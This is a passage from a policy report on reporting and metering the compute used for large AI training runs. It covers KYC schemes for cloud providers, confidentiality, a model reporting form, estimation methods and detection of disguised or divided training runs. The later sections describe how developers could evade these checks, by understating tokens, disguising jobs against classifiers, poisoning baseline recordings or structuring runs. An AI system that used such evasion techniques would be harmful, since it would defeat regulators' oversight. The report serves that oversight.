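Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because they thought most customers would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, given that the costs of AI projects differ by orders of magnitude. That was plausible when only a handful of models would have qualified. It is less plausible if tens or hundreds of models pass 10^26 operations by 2030, as Epoch AI projects, and a regulator should expect many warnings about customers that stop at 60 or 90 per cent of the threshold.

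### The Egan and Heim scheme

Egan and Heim based their scheme on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for banks, which also have to watch accounts and report suspicious activity. Their threshold is a total number of operations. They suggested setting it at first to the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, and reviewing the threshold regularly with industry. They would lower it as algorithms improved and raise it if society became better able to cope with powerful models. By December 2023 they supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Biden's executive order had just introduced.

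Above the threshold, the provider would collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address and tax number, and a list of its directors, managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also collect date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an identity document number. A beneficial owner here is anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check this information against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute is for, and look into anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

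The provider would then monitor customers at a high level. It would ask questions if a customer said it was serving a finished model but its usage looked like training, or if a contract grew well beyond the stated project.

Providers would keep most of this information and report to the government only on customers that match a "high-risk" profile. Some signs in the profile are simple to check, such as a name on a sanctions list. Others require judgement, such as strong ties to a country of concern, an unclear source of funds, or a request for much more compute than today's leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, carry out spot checks and impose penalties, and it could order a provider to stop serving a customer.

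Reporting only exceptions keeps the government's files small and leaves ordinary customers alone. Heim and colleagues later similarly suggested that providers might report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But a regulator cannot tell a provider with no high-risk customers from one that has not looked for them. Two providers may also judge the same "strong ties" differently.

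The scheme also covers customers' identities in much more detail than their compute use. The Commerce Department would learn the name of a worrying customer but would have no routine figures on how much compute everyone else used, so it could not compare customers' use with a data centre's total. The six-monthly regional figures that Heim and Egan added partly fill this gap. A short monthly return on every large customer would fill more of it, and providers with no large customers would report zero. This would take providers little extra work, since they already have the figures for their invoices.

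### Provider, developer or both

A provider can report with confidence how many chips a customer used and for how long. It has no direct stake in whether a model crosses a threshold, apart from wanting to keep the customer. But it can only repeat what the customer says about the purpose of the work, which Egan and Heim concede is hard to verify.

A developer can report the number of operations in a single run, the model's purpose and the plans for it. But thresholds burden developers, so they also have the strongest reason to report a figure just below one. If the developer and the cloud provider both file reports, the regulator gets the best available information for each field and can compare the two reports where they overlap. The additional work is modest for developers that must calculate their training compute anyway. When one company is both provider and developer, a second report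 adds little, and the regulator has to inspect more itself.

"Provider" can be ambiguous, because one firm may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent them out. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thought this understandable, since nobody had required operators to disclose such details and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that firms that supply only the building and the power may know little about who ultimately uses the chips. If the reporting duty fell on the building's owner, the owner might therefore be unable to identify the customer. It makes more sense to place the duty on whichever firm assigns accelerators to users, and to have resellers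 file reports on their own customers.

A form's scope can make its figures hard to check against each other. Malaysia's planned disclosure will cover only chips under US export controls, but data centres will also have to report their electricity consumption. If a site has other chips too, its electricity figure will include power used by chips that are missing from the chip count, so the two figures will not match even when both are correct.

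### Confidentiality

A usage report can reveal a developer's commercial plans. A competitor who learned that a developer had reserved 50,000 accelerators from March to June could guess the size of that developer's next model and roughly when it would be released. An investor could trade on the same information. Cloud providers that build their own models would also want to know what compute their rivals rent from other providers.

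As a precaution, the regulator can keep customers' names separate from their usage figures. It gives each large customer a code, providers report the customer's usage under that code, and only a few named officials can open the list that links codes to companies. All providers have to use the same code for the same customer, or nobody can add up its use. Providers can keep the personal details in Egan and Heim's list, such as home addresses and identity numbers, and report only that they have checked them and when.

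Replacing customer names with codes offers limited protection. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organisations that trained at the scale of 10^26 operations in 2023, so anyone in the industry who saw "customer 17, 50,000 chips, Texas" would have a short list of candidates. The rules on who may read the reports matter more than the codes. Only the unit that enforces the thresholds, its auditors and, in a dispute, a court should have access. Publishing only regional totals, some months late, would let outsiders follow the trend without learning about any one developer.

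Providers should not read one another's reports. Heim and Egan recommend that information flow only from industry to government, partly because competitors that exchange customer data may break antitrust law. If providers need to know whether they share a customer, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method by which two parties learn only which entries appear on both their lists.

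Reporting on customers abroad is harder, because a French developer, for example, may object to a report that goes to the US government. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider report instead to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that the two governments agree on what to exchange. This would probably ease allies' concerns, but the US regulator would then depend on how quickly and fully the other government passes the information on.

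### Burden, lost customers and surveillance

The best figure for critics of KYC comes from the financial sector, where complying with rules against financial crime cost institutions in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022, according to an industry estimate that Heim and Egan cite. Heim and Egan reply that banks must check every customer and report transactions above $10,000, while a threshold of 10^26 operations affects a few companies that are spending hundreds of millions of dollars. This is convincing for a threshold of 10^26, but not for every threshold. A customer with 758 H100s would pay about $33 million a year at $5 per GPU-hour and $13 million at $2, and there are many more companies of that size.

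Heim and Egan also answer the complaint that providers already investigate large customers. They point out that companies sometimes do only what the law strictly requires, and that a common scheme would make reports consistent. One might add that a provider's own checks mainly establish whether the customer can pay, not who owns it.

Losing foreign customers is a more serious risk, as advocates of reporting say themselves. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, customers who care about privacy may move to providers in countries with fewer rules. In another paper, Heim and Egan add that American providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. Factors such as laws that keep data in a region and the delay on long-distance connections discourage customers from leaving for a while. In the longer run, both papers rely on other countries adopting similar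 rules, with access to American chips as an incentive.

The November rule attaches its duties to the chips, so they still apply when the chips change owner. But the rule does not cover compute that a Chinese company rents inside the United States because, as National Law Review notes, chips in a US data centre have not been exported. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they need. A new reporting duty should therefore allow time to renegotiate those contracts, or override their confidentiality clauses by law.

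On surveillance, Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs no access to code or data, only to figures the provider already uses for billing. This is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because the government would now receive those figures too, and governments ask cloud companies for a great deal of data. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to get access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Europe's highest court struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Officials' promises will not persuade many foreign customers, but a statute can meet much of this concern if it bars other uses of the reports and sets a date for deleting them.

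### A model form

A provider could fill in the form below from its billing system, except for the customer's statement of purpose. The provider files it every month for each customer with access to more than about 80 million aggregate TPP, the equivalent of 5,000 H100s. A customer with 5,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation would need 19 months to reach 10^26 operations, so the threshold leaves some margin for customers that also rent elsewhere. A provider with no customer above the threshold files a return of zero.

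The example entries describe an invented customer that began using 25,000 H100s on 1 February 2027. By 31 March it has passed half of the 10^26 threshold, so the provider sends the form within three days instead of waiting for its usual date. At the same pace, the customer will pass 80 per cent on 5 May and reach the threshold on 28 May. Its throughput stays below the 1.3 × 10^19 that would have triggered a notice by itself.

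| Field | What the provider enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Filer | Name, role (provider or reseller), whether the use is in-house, and the officer who signs | Provider; outside customer |
| 2. Customer | Regulator's code, country of the ultimate parent, date of the last ownership check | C-0417; Canada; 12 January 2027 |
| 3. Reason for filing | Monthly return; notice at 50, 80 or 100% of the threshold; high throughput; change of owner or purpose | Monthly return and 50% notice |
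| 4. Period | Dates covered, and the date the customer's count began | 1–31 March; since 1 February |
| 5. Hardware | Chip model, sites, and whether fast links join the chips | H100; one site; yes |
| 6. Capacity | Most chips accessible at once, and their aggregate TPP | 25,000; 396 million |
| 7. Accelerator-hours | In the period, and since the count began | 18.6 million; 35.4 million |
| 8. Operations | In the period and since the count began, with the peak and utilisation used and whether the provider measured or assumed them | 2.7 × 10^25; 5.0 × 10^25; 40% of 989 trillion, assumed |
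| 9. Throughput | Highest average over any seven days | 9.9 × 10^18 per second |
| 10. Purpose | The customer's description, and any usage that does not fit it | Training a language model; nothing that conflicts |

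## Metering a large training run

In the model form, the provider assumed that its customer's chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak. If they ran at 20 per cent, the customer had performed 2.5 × 10^25 operations by the end of March, not 5.0 × 10^25, and the provider sent its warning far too early. Providers can improve on such assumptions with readings from chip counters, power meters or networks, and developers can calculate their totals from the design of the model, but all of these methods give estimates. Even the developer has no exact count, because drivers, compilers and instruction sets all affect how many operations a chip performs, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

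### From chips and hours

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds the customer used them, H the peak throughput of one chip, and U the utilisation. The provider has N and L in its billing records and can look up H in the chip's data sheet. If the customer adds chips during the run, the provider calculates C separately for each period and adds the results.

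The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculate the compute used, as an example, to train an image model for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and utilisation of 50 per cent, the total is 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 operations.

Utilisation is the weakest part of the estimate. Erben and colleagues say it usually ranges from 20 to 60 per cent for language models, so a provider that assumes 40 per cent for every customer will report twice the true compute for a customer at 20 per cent and two-thirds of it for a customer at 60 per cent.

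The method works for any kind of training, because the provider doesn't need to know whether the chips were used to train on text, run games of self-play or generate practice problems. For the same reason, the method cannot separate these activities if a law counts only some of them.

### From the model and its data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

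C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Another of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

Only the developer knows both the model size and the data volume, and it may not want to share them. Erben and colleagues expect developers to guard these numbers more closely than utilisation.

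The formula needs adjusting for some designs. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so P should include only the active ones. A developer that enters 400 billion parameters for a model that uses 40 billion per token overstates its compute tenfold. Image models that apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture perform more operations than the formula predicts. So do language models that train on very long texts, because relating each token to the others takes more operations as the text gets longer.

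The Commission's guidelines try to exclude that last case by limiting the formula to "large" models, meaning those whose parameter count is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. This test excludes nothing in practice, since a model with 405 billion parameters would pass it with inputs of up to almost five trillion tokens. The 2020 scaling laws paper that the guidelines cite for the formula instead compares one-twelfth of the number of input tokens with the width of the model's layers, which is in the thousands. A regulator that adopts the formula should use that version of the test.

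### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is well behind today's largest models, but Meta published the figures that both methods need. The model has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 30.84 million H100 chip-hours.

| Estimate | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
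| Peak capacity of the chips | 30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| From hardware, at the 38 to 43 per cent utilisation reported for the run | Peak capacity × 0.38 to 0.43 | 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 |

Dividing the first result by the second gives an effective utilisation of about 35 per cent. This is a little below the reported range, probably because the hours include restarts, slow periods and some work outside the main run.

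A provider that reported capacity would put this run above the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws, while one that reported operations would put it at less than half of that. Both providers would be reporting honestly, and either figure would be acceptable on a form that specified only "compute used".

The provider could still answer the legal question without knowing the utilisation. The run comes to 2.2 × 10^25 operations at 20 per cent utilisation and 6.6 × 10^25 at 60 per cent, so anywhere in that range it is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below 10^26. For many customers, the regulator needs only a range like this.

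The same arithmetic can reveal a wrong input. Published accounts often describe Llama 3's training as 16,384 accelerators running for 54 days, which is 21 million hours. To perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations in that time, the chips would have had to run at 50 per cent utilisation, well above what Meta reported. The 54 days were only part of the run. At 30.84 million hours, the full run would have taken the same number of chips about 78 days.

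### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues also calculated Llama 3.1's training compute in more detail, accounting for the long texts that made up about 5 per cent of the training. This gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, which differs from the simple formula's result by about 6 per cent.

The two methods differ from each other by more than that. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, and the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. These developers chose to publish their figures, so the comparison shows how much honest estimates differ. A developer with something to hide could produce a wider gap or a suspiciously narrow one.

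An error of this size matters little for a model far from a threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations. No plausible metering error would bring such a model below 10^25. But a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations could easily be measured as above or below 10^26, depending on the method.

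Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 18 per cent of each. This method works for honest errors but works badly against dishonest ones, because a developer that understates its tokens by a factor of four still halves the mean. A regulator would do better to keep both estimates and ask for an explanation when they differ by more than a factor of, say, 1.5.

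There is a further catch in using one method to check the other. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens they process per second:

U = 6 × P × (D / L) / (N × H)

If the provider puts this figure into the hardware formula, N, L and H cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D. The two estimates will then agree even if the developer has invented the number of parameters. Dual reporting works as a check only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as the provider's own counters. Otherwise, the hardware data give only an upper limit on the number of operations, the peak capacity of the chips for the hours billed, and the developer may have performed far fewer.

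### From chip counters

The busy counter that operators usually watch is no use for counting operations, but modern accelerators also have counters that record the share of clock cycles in which the units for multiplying matrices are active. Nearly all the arithmetic of training happens in those units. For each chip and each interval between readings, the estimate is

operations ≈ A × f × k × t

where A is the active share of cycles, f the clock rate, k the operations the chip can perform in one cycle, and t the length of the interval in seconds. The provider adds up the results for all chips and intervals.

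A provider can miscount operations in several ways. Chips slow down when they get hot or reach a power limit, so a provider that uses the advertised clock rate instead of the actual one will count operations that never happened. It can also use the wrong value of k for the number format, or count a unit as active while part of it is multiplying zeros added only to fill out a matrix.

Even a perfect counter would not match the developer's figure. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when training works backwards through the model. Recalculating everything adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the counter shows a third more operations than the formula. The Commission leaves this repeated work out of a model's total. A provider may therefore count 4 × 10^25 operations for a customer that correctly reports 3 × 10^25.

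Erben and colleagues also note that operators cannot currently measure utilisation separately for several programs on the same chip. If a customer trains one model and runs another on the same chips, the readings cover both. Such sharing is probably rare in the largest training runs, because developers want the whole chip's memory for training.

Very large clusters also produce more data than a regulator could use. With 100,000 chips, a component fails about every half hour, and the logs of individual chips are full of gaps and replacements. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. But the provider should keep the detailed logs, because an average cannot show whether somebody left out a few thousand chips.

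A regulator could measure the accuracy of a provider's counters fairly cheaply by having the provider run a test program with a known number of operations on a few hundred chips and compare the counters' reading with the true figure. The provider would run the test once for each number format, with the chips at their normal temperature. A result from one type of chip would not apply to another.

### From power draw

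An electricity meter requires no access to the customer's machines, and a chip cannot compute without drawing power. The difficulty lies in getting from energy to operations. A simplified formula for one chip's power is

power = idle power + a × R + b × M

where R is the operations per second, M the bytes moving to and from memory per second, and a and b are constants that somebody has to measure for each type of chip.

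Suppose a chip draws 100 watts when idle, plus 50 watts for every 100 trillion operations per second and 100 watts for every terabyte of memory traffic per second. It draws 500 watts if it performs 600 trillion operations and moves 1 terabyte each second, and also if it performs 200 trillion operations and moves 3 terabytes each second. The meter shows the same reading for both jobs, although the first performs three times as many operations.

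Power isn't proportional to operations within a single job either. If the chip in the first case slows from 600 trillion operations per second to 200 trillion and its memory traffic stays the same, its power falls from 500 watts to 300, so it performs a third as many operations per second but uses three-fifths of the power.

The constants also change with how the operator runs the chip. The power used to switch circuits rises with the clock rate and with the square of the voltage, and a chip needs more voltage to run faster. An operator that lowers the clock rate by 20 per cent and the voltage by 10 per cent saves about 35 per cent of this power, so the chip performs about 23 per cent more operations per unit of energy. Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers takes less energy than on 16-bit numbers. A meter for a whole building also measures the energy used by cooling, storage and network equipment.

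Without calibration, a meter adds little information, as Llama 3.1 shows. An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, so the model's 30.84 million chip-hours would take 21.6 gigawatt-hours at full power. At full speed and full power, the chip performs about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. Multiplying the energy by this rate gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is the peak capacity again. A lower meter reading would reduce the estimate, but the reading alone would not show whether the chips had performed fewer operations or performed them more efficiently.

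*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses power meters as one way for rival governments to check each other's computing. An inspector would compare the jobs a data centre declares with the total computing indicated by the meters. The paper concludes that the approach still poses unsolved technical problems, and its list of open research problems includes predicting the best achievable utilisation, and the corresponding power draw, for a given job and cluster. A provider needs much the same prediction to estimate the number of operations from its electricity records.

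For now, power measurements are more useful for checking a provider's claims than for estimating how much compute was used. If a provider reports that 10,000 H100s were idle for a month, but the chips drew close to 7 megawatts throughout, the report is wrong.

### From memory and network traffic

A provider could also try to infer operations from the data that moves into and out of the chips. For memory traffic, it would multiply the bytes moved by the operations per byte, but the number of operations per byte varies widely. In 16-bit training, each parameter occupies two bytes. If the chip fetches a parameter and uses it for a single token, it performs two operations, or one per byte. If it uses the parameter for 4,000 tokens before fetching the next, it performs 4,000 operations per byte. Other memory traffic narrows this range in practice, but not enough for a provider to meter operations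 from memory traffic alone.

Network traffic contains more information about training. Developers usually train several copies of a model at once on different portions of the data. After each step, the copies exchange their corrections, one number for each parameter, so that they all stay the same. A provider that sees this exchange can estimate the number of parameters from its size and the number of steps from how often it happens. The total is then

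C ≈ 6 × P × tokens per step × number of steps

The provider cannot see how many tokens the developer processes per step. Erben and colleagues cite 16 million for Llama 3.1. A step of that size takes 3.9 × 10^19 operations, which 16,384 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation complete in about six seconds, so a provider would see a burst of traffic every six seconds. But a developer that used 8 million tokens per step at 20 per cent utilisation would produce bursts at the same interval with half the operations. Utilisation of 20 per cent is realistic, since Reflection reported 21 per cent for Beam.

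The size of the exchange is also hard to interpret. Developers can compress the corrections, and most large runs split each copy of the model among many chips, which creates other traffic between the bursts. The provider needs to know the layout of the job to tell this traffic from the exchange. Network data is better suited to recognising that a job is training than to counting its operations, though it can serve as a rough check on a developer that has already stated its model size and tokens per step.

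### The European Commission's rules

The Commission lets developers use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. They must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines describe a formula based on the hardware and another based on the model, and developers can choose whichever suits the activity they are estimating.

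The margin is wide because developers may have to give an estimate before training ends, when they can only predict utilisation. The two Llama estimates are well within it. A provider that assumes 40 per cent utilisation without further information could fall outside it, because its estimate is within the margin only if actual utilisation is between 28 and 52 per cent.

The margin leaves some doubt about whether developers near the threshold are covered. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The European Commission could reasonably ask any developer that reports more than about 7.7 × 10^24 for a second estimate made by a different method.

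The guidelines define training compute in two ways, so a developer cannot compare one total with both thresholds. Developers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, for which the guide figure is 10^23 operations. They count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, for which the threshold is 10^25 operations.

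### Reinforcement learning and the growth of later training

What a developer chooses to count can change the total by more than any metering error. In reinforcement learning, generating one token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on one attempt in four, each token it trains on requires 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter, of which the standard formula counts six.

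The imbalance can be much larger. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

They recommend counting any computation that updates the model directly or that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games qualify because they would be much less useful for training a different system. The Commission's general rule of counting whatever contributes to capabilities should lead to the same result. The guidelines do not count the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts.

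Developers differ greatly in how much compute they spend after initial training:

| Model | Later training as a share of the whole | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 1% | Operations in fine-tuning, estimated by Erben and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 20% | Compute, from an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | Under 2% | Accelerator-hours |
| Beam (2026) | About 69% | Accelerator-hours, comparing initial training with reinforcement learning |

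Beam's share of operations is probably smaller than its share of hours. If initial training ran at 18 per cent utilisation, reinforcement learning contributed 38 per cent of all operations at 5 per cent utilisation, or 55 per cent at 10 per cent. A provider should use separate utilisation figures for the two stages, because applying a single figure to the whole project would make the total badly wrong.

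### What else should count

Synthetic data is text or other material that one model produces for training another. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate data that other developers could reuse, partly so that companies that generate their data and companies that buy it are treated the same way. The Commission's approach seems better suited to measuring capability, because developers can use compute to improve a model by generating and filtering data. But a developer that buys data may not know how much compute the seller used, so it needs a default figure that it is allowed to report.

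Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model toward the small model's total. Developers therefore don't have to count the same large model again for every small one, but a small model may be far more capable than one would expect from that total. Erben and colleagues list the treatment of distillation as an unresolved question.

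The guidelines exclude failed runs and exploratory experiments from a model's total if people only learned from them. They also exclude compute used to evaluate a model or test it for dangerous behaviour, which is sensible because more testing should not bring a developer closer to a legal threshold. Interruptions within a run matter less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures reduced Llama 3's utilisation by only about 1 per cent, although Beam lost more to restarts.

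A provider cannot make any of these distinctions from its records. It should report everything the customer used, and the developer should report what went into each model and account for the rest. If a customer has used 2 × 10^26 operations and declares one model trained with 6 × 10^25, the regulator can ask about the other 1.4 × 10^26. Some of it will have gone to experiments, and the developer can produce the records. Having to account for the remainder also makes it harder for a developer to relabel a compute-intensive stage of training as research.

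Fine-tuning by the original developer counts in full under the AI Act. For other companies that modify a model, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guide figure is a third of the original training compute. To exceed it, a company modifying Llama 3.1 405B would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Few companies would have reached this with ordinary fine-tuning, but one that applied reinforcement learning on Beam's scale to someone else's model might.

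Counting all the compute used in later training still does not capture its effect. In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after initial training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They did not think this was a reason to count the operations, because the known relation between compute and performance applied only to initial training. With later training at 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and probably higher for Beam, leaving it out would now make the total wrong even as a measure of the compute used.

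The guidelines count operations the same way at any precision, so an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each add one to the total. Erben and colleagues support this because, for the same number of operations, precision makes only a marginal difference to capability. The rule is easy for a developer to apply but harder for a provider, which has to know the number format to choose the right peak speed for the chip. For chips that work in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed for the shortest format. This can overstate the total, by up to a factor of two if most of the work used 16-bit numbers, but the customer can correct the figure by disclosing the format.

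### The methods compared

The accuracy figures below assume that the inputs are reported honestly. The figures for utilisation use the range of 20 to 60 per cent, and the figure for power comes from the invented example above.

| Method | Who can apply it | Accuracy | Intrusiveness | Ease of falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips × hours × peak | Provider | A ceiling, 1.7 to 5 times the true total | Low: uses billing data | Very hard for the customer; easy for the provider |
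| The same, with 40% utilisation assumed | Provider | From a third too low to twice too high | Low | As above, and the provider can also pick a convenient utilisation |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | Developer | About 6% low for Llama 3.1; much too low for reinforcement learning | High: reveals model size and data volume | Easy for the developer, up to the chips' peak capacity |
| Chip counters | Provider with access to the chips | Up to a third above the developer's figure because of repeated work; worse with the wrong clock rate or number format | Medium: shows how the job runs | Costly for the customer; easy for the provider |
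| Power draw | Provider, or anyone with a meter | Threefold differences in operations at the same power | Low | Hard for the customer to reduce without slowing the job; easy for the provider unless someone else controls the meter |
| Memory traffic | Provider with access to the chips | Too variable to use alone | Medium | The customer can change it by rearranging the job |
| Network traffic | Provider | A factor of two or more if tokens per step are unknown | Medium to high: can reveal model size | The customer can compress or pad it, at some cost in speed |

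## Telling training from other work and adding up divided runs

A customer that performs 10^26 operations in a year may have trained one very large model, trained fifty small ones, or answered millions of users' questions with a finished model. To tell these cases apart, a provider must judge from outside what kind of work each large job is doing, which is called workload classification. Someone must then work out whether several smaller jobs are parts of one large run. Dividing a run to keep each part below a reporting threshold is called structuring, a term from banking, where some customers split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report.

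### Signs of a training run

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to stand out because they use tens of thousands of linked accelerators and keep them busy at a fairly constant level. The machines also exchange data in regular patterns, which depend on how the developer has split up the model, and little data passes between the job and the internet while it runs. Serving a finished model usually looks different, because the load rises and falls with demand and the answers go out to users. No single sign is enough to identify training, since a large weather simulation also keeps many linked machines busy for days.

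Heim and colleagues turn these signs into a process with four steps:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a leading model at a reasonable cost and speed.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records what they look like.
3. It uses these recordings to set thresholds for each kind of job, or to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones.
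4. When a customer requests or uses one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity, asks what the job is, checks the answer with the classifier, and investigates if the result is unclear.

The first step uses only billing records and rules out nearly all customers. The second step is more expensive because a single test job on 10,000 accelerators would cost about $480,000 a day at $2 per accelerator-hour. It therefore makes sense for providers with similar hardware to share recordings, as Heim and colleagues suggest.

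### How well classifiers work

The best-known early results come from the MIT Supercloud dataset of 2022, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs. Classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with about 95 per cent accuracy. Telling training from serving is a somewhat different task, and Heim and colleagues had other reasons not to expect the same accuracy on the largest jobs. Researchers had mostly run the dataset's jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and the jobs covered few hardware configurations. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when each error can mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

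In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded the power, temperature, memory use and other readings of nine types of Nvidia GPU once a second during 1,404 runs. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. In five further rounds, they disguised training jobs and retrained the classifier to catch them. It caught at least 90 per cent of the training under 15 of the 20 kinds of disguise, even when it had not been trained on that kind. It caught only 43 to 87 per cent when the disguise's designer had studied an earlier version of the classifier. No job used more than eight GPUs.

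These readings come from software on the monitored machine, so they are adequate when a provider monitors a customer but not when a regulator monitors the provider. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. Using five seconds of current measurements, their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models it had not been trained on. Its detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for the disguise that was hardest to detect. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters raised this to at least 98 per cent.

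A meter on the building's supply is easier to install. In ordinary training, all the chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for this rhythm. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. But all the recordings were simulated, and other equipment that switches on and off at a similar pace would also cause false alarms.

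All three methods look for training, but a provider that collects declarations can do a simpler check of whether a job matches what the customer declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded one GPU while it was idle or serving a model, and then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 periods of training hidden among the serving, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, most of which was idle time. At that rate, 10,000 chips checked separately would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine readings from many chips. The initial recordings also have to be free of training. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training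 altogether and gave no sign of the failure.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a year, of which 10 are reportable, and its classifier mislabels 5 per cent of the reportable jobs and 5 per cent of the rest. It would correctly flag nine or ten reportable jobs but also wrongly flag about 50 others, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier seems to do far better partly because about 62 per cent of their runs were training. It was right 97 per cent of the time when it flagged a run as training, but with the same error rates and 10 reportable jobs in 1,000, it would flag about 40 jobs, 30 of them wrongly.

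The most effective remedy is to use the classifier on fewer jobs. If billing records show that only 100 of the 1,000 jobs had enough chips for long enough to reach the threshold, the classifier wrongly flags four or five jobs instead of 50. The provider could also run a second classifier on the jobs flagged from all 1,000. If it had the same error rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first classifier's, about nine correct flags and two or three wrong ones would remain. The mistakes are probably related, though, because a serving job that resembles training on one meter may well resemble it on another.

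The 5 per cent miss rate is for customers who do not disguise their jobs. If all 10 reportable customers used the disguise that was hardest to detect in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the provider would miss five or six of them. A provider that fears penalties for missing one may report everything its classifier flags and leave the regulator to work out which jobs are reportable.

### Adding up a customer's jobs

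In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) describe a two-stage method that is designed to miss fewer training runs, even if it raises more false alarms.

The first stage sorts each job into "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". If the customer declares a job as training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, the provider compares the job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth (the amount of data the machines can pass to each other per second). A job above all three thresholds counts as training, a job above one or two as potentially training, and a job below all three as non-training. Where a law sets a limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for a single job, so that this stage does not exclude the pieces of a divided run.

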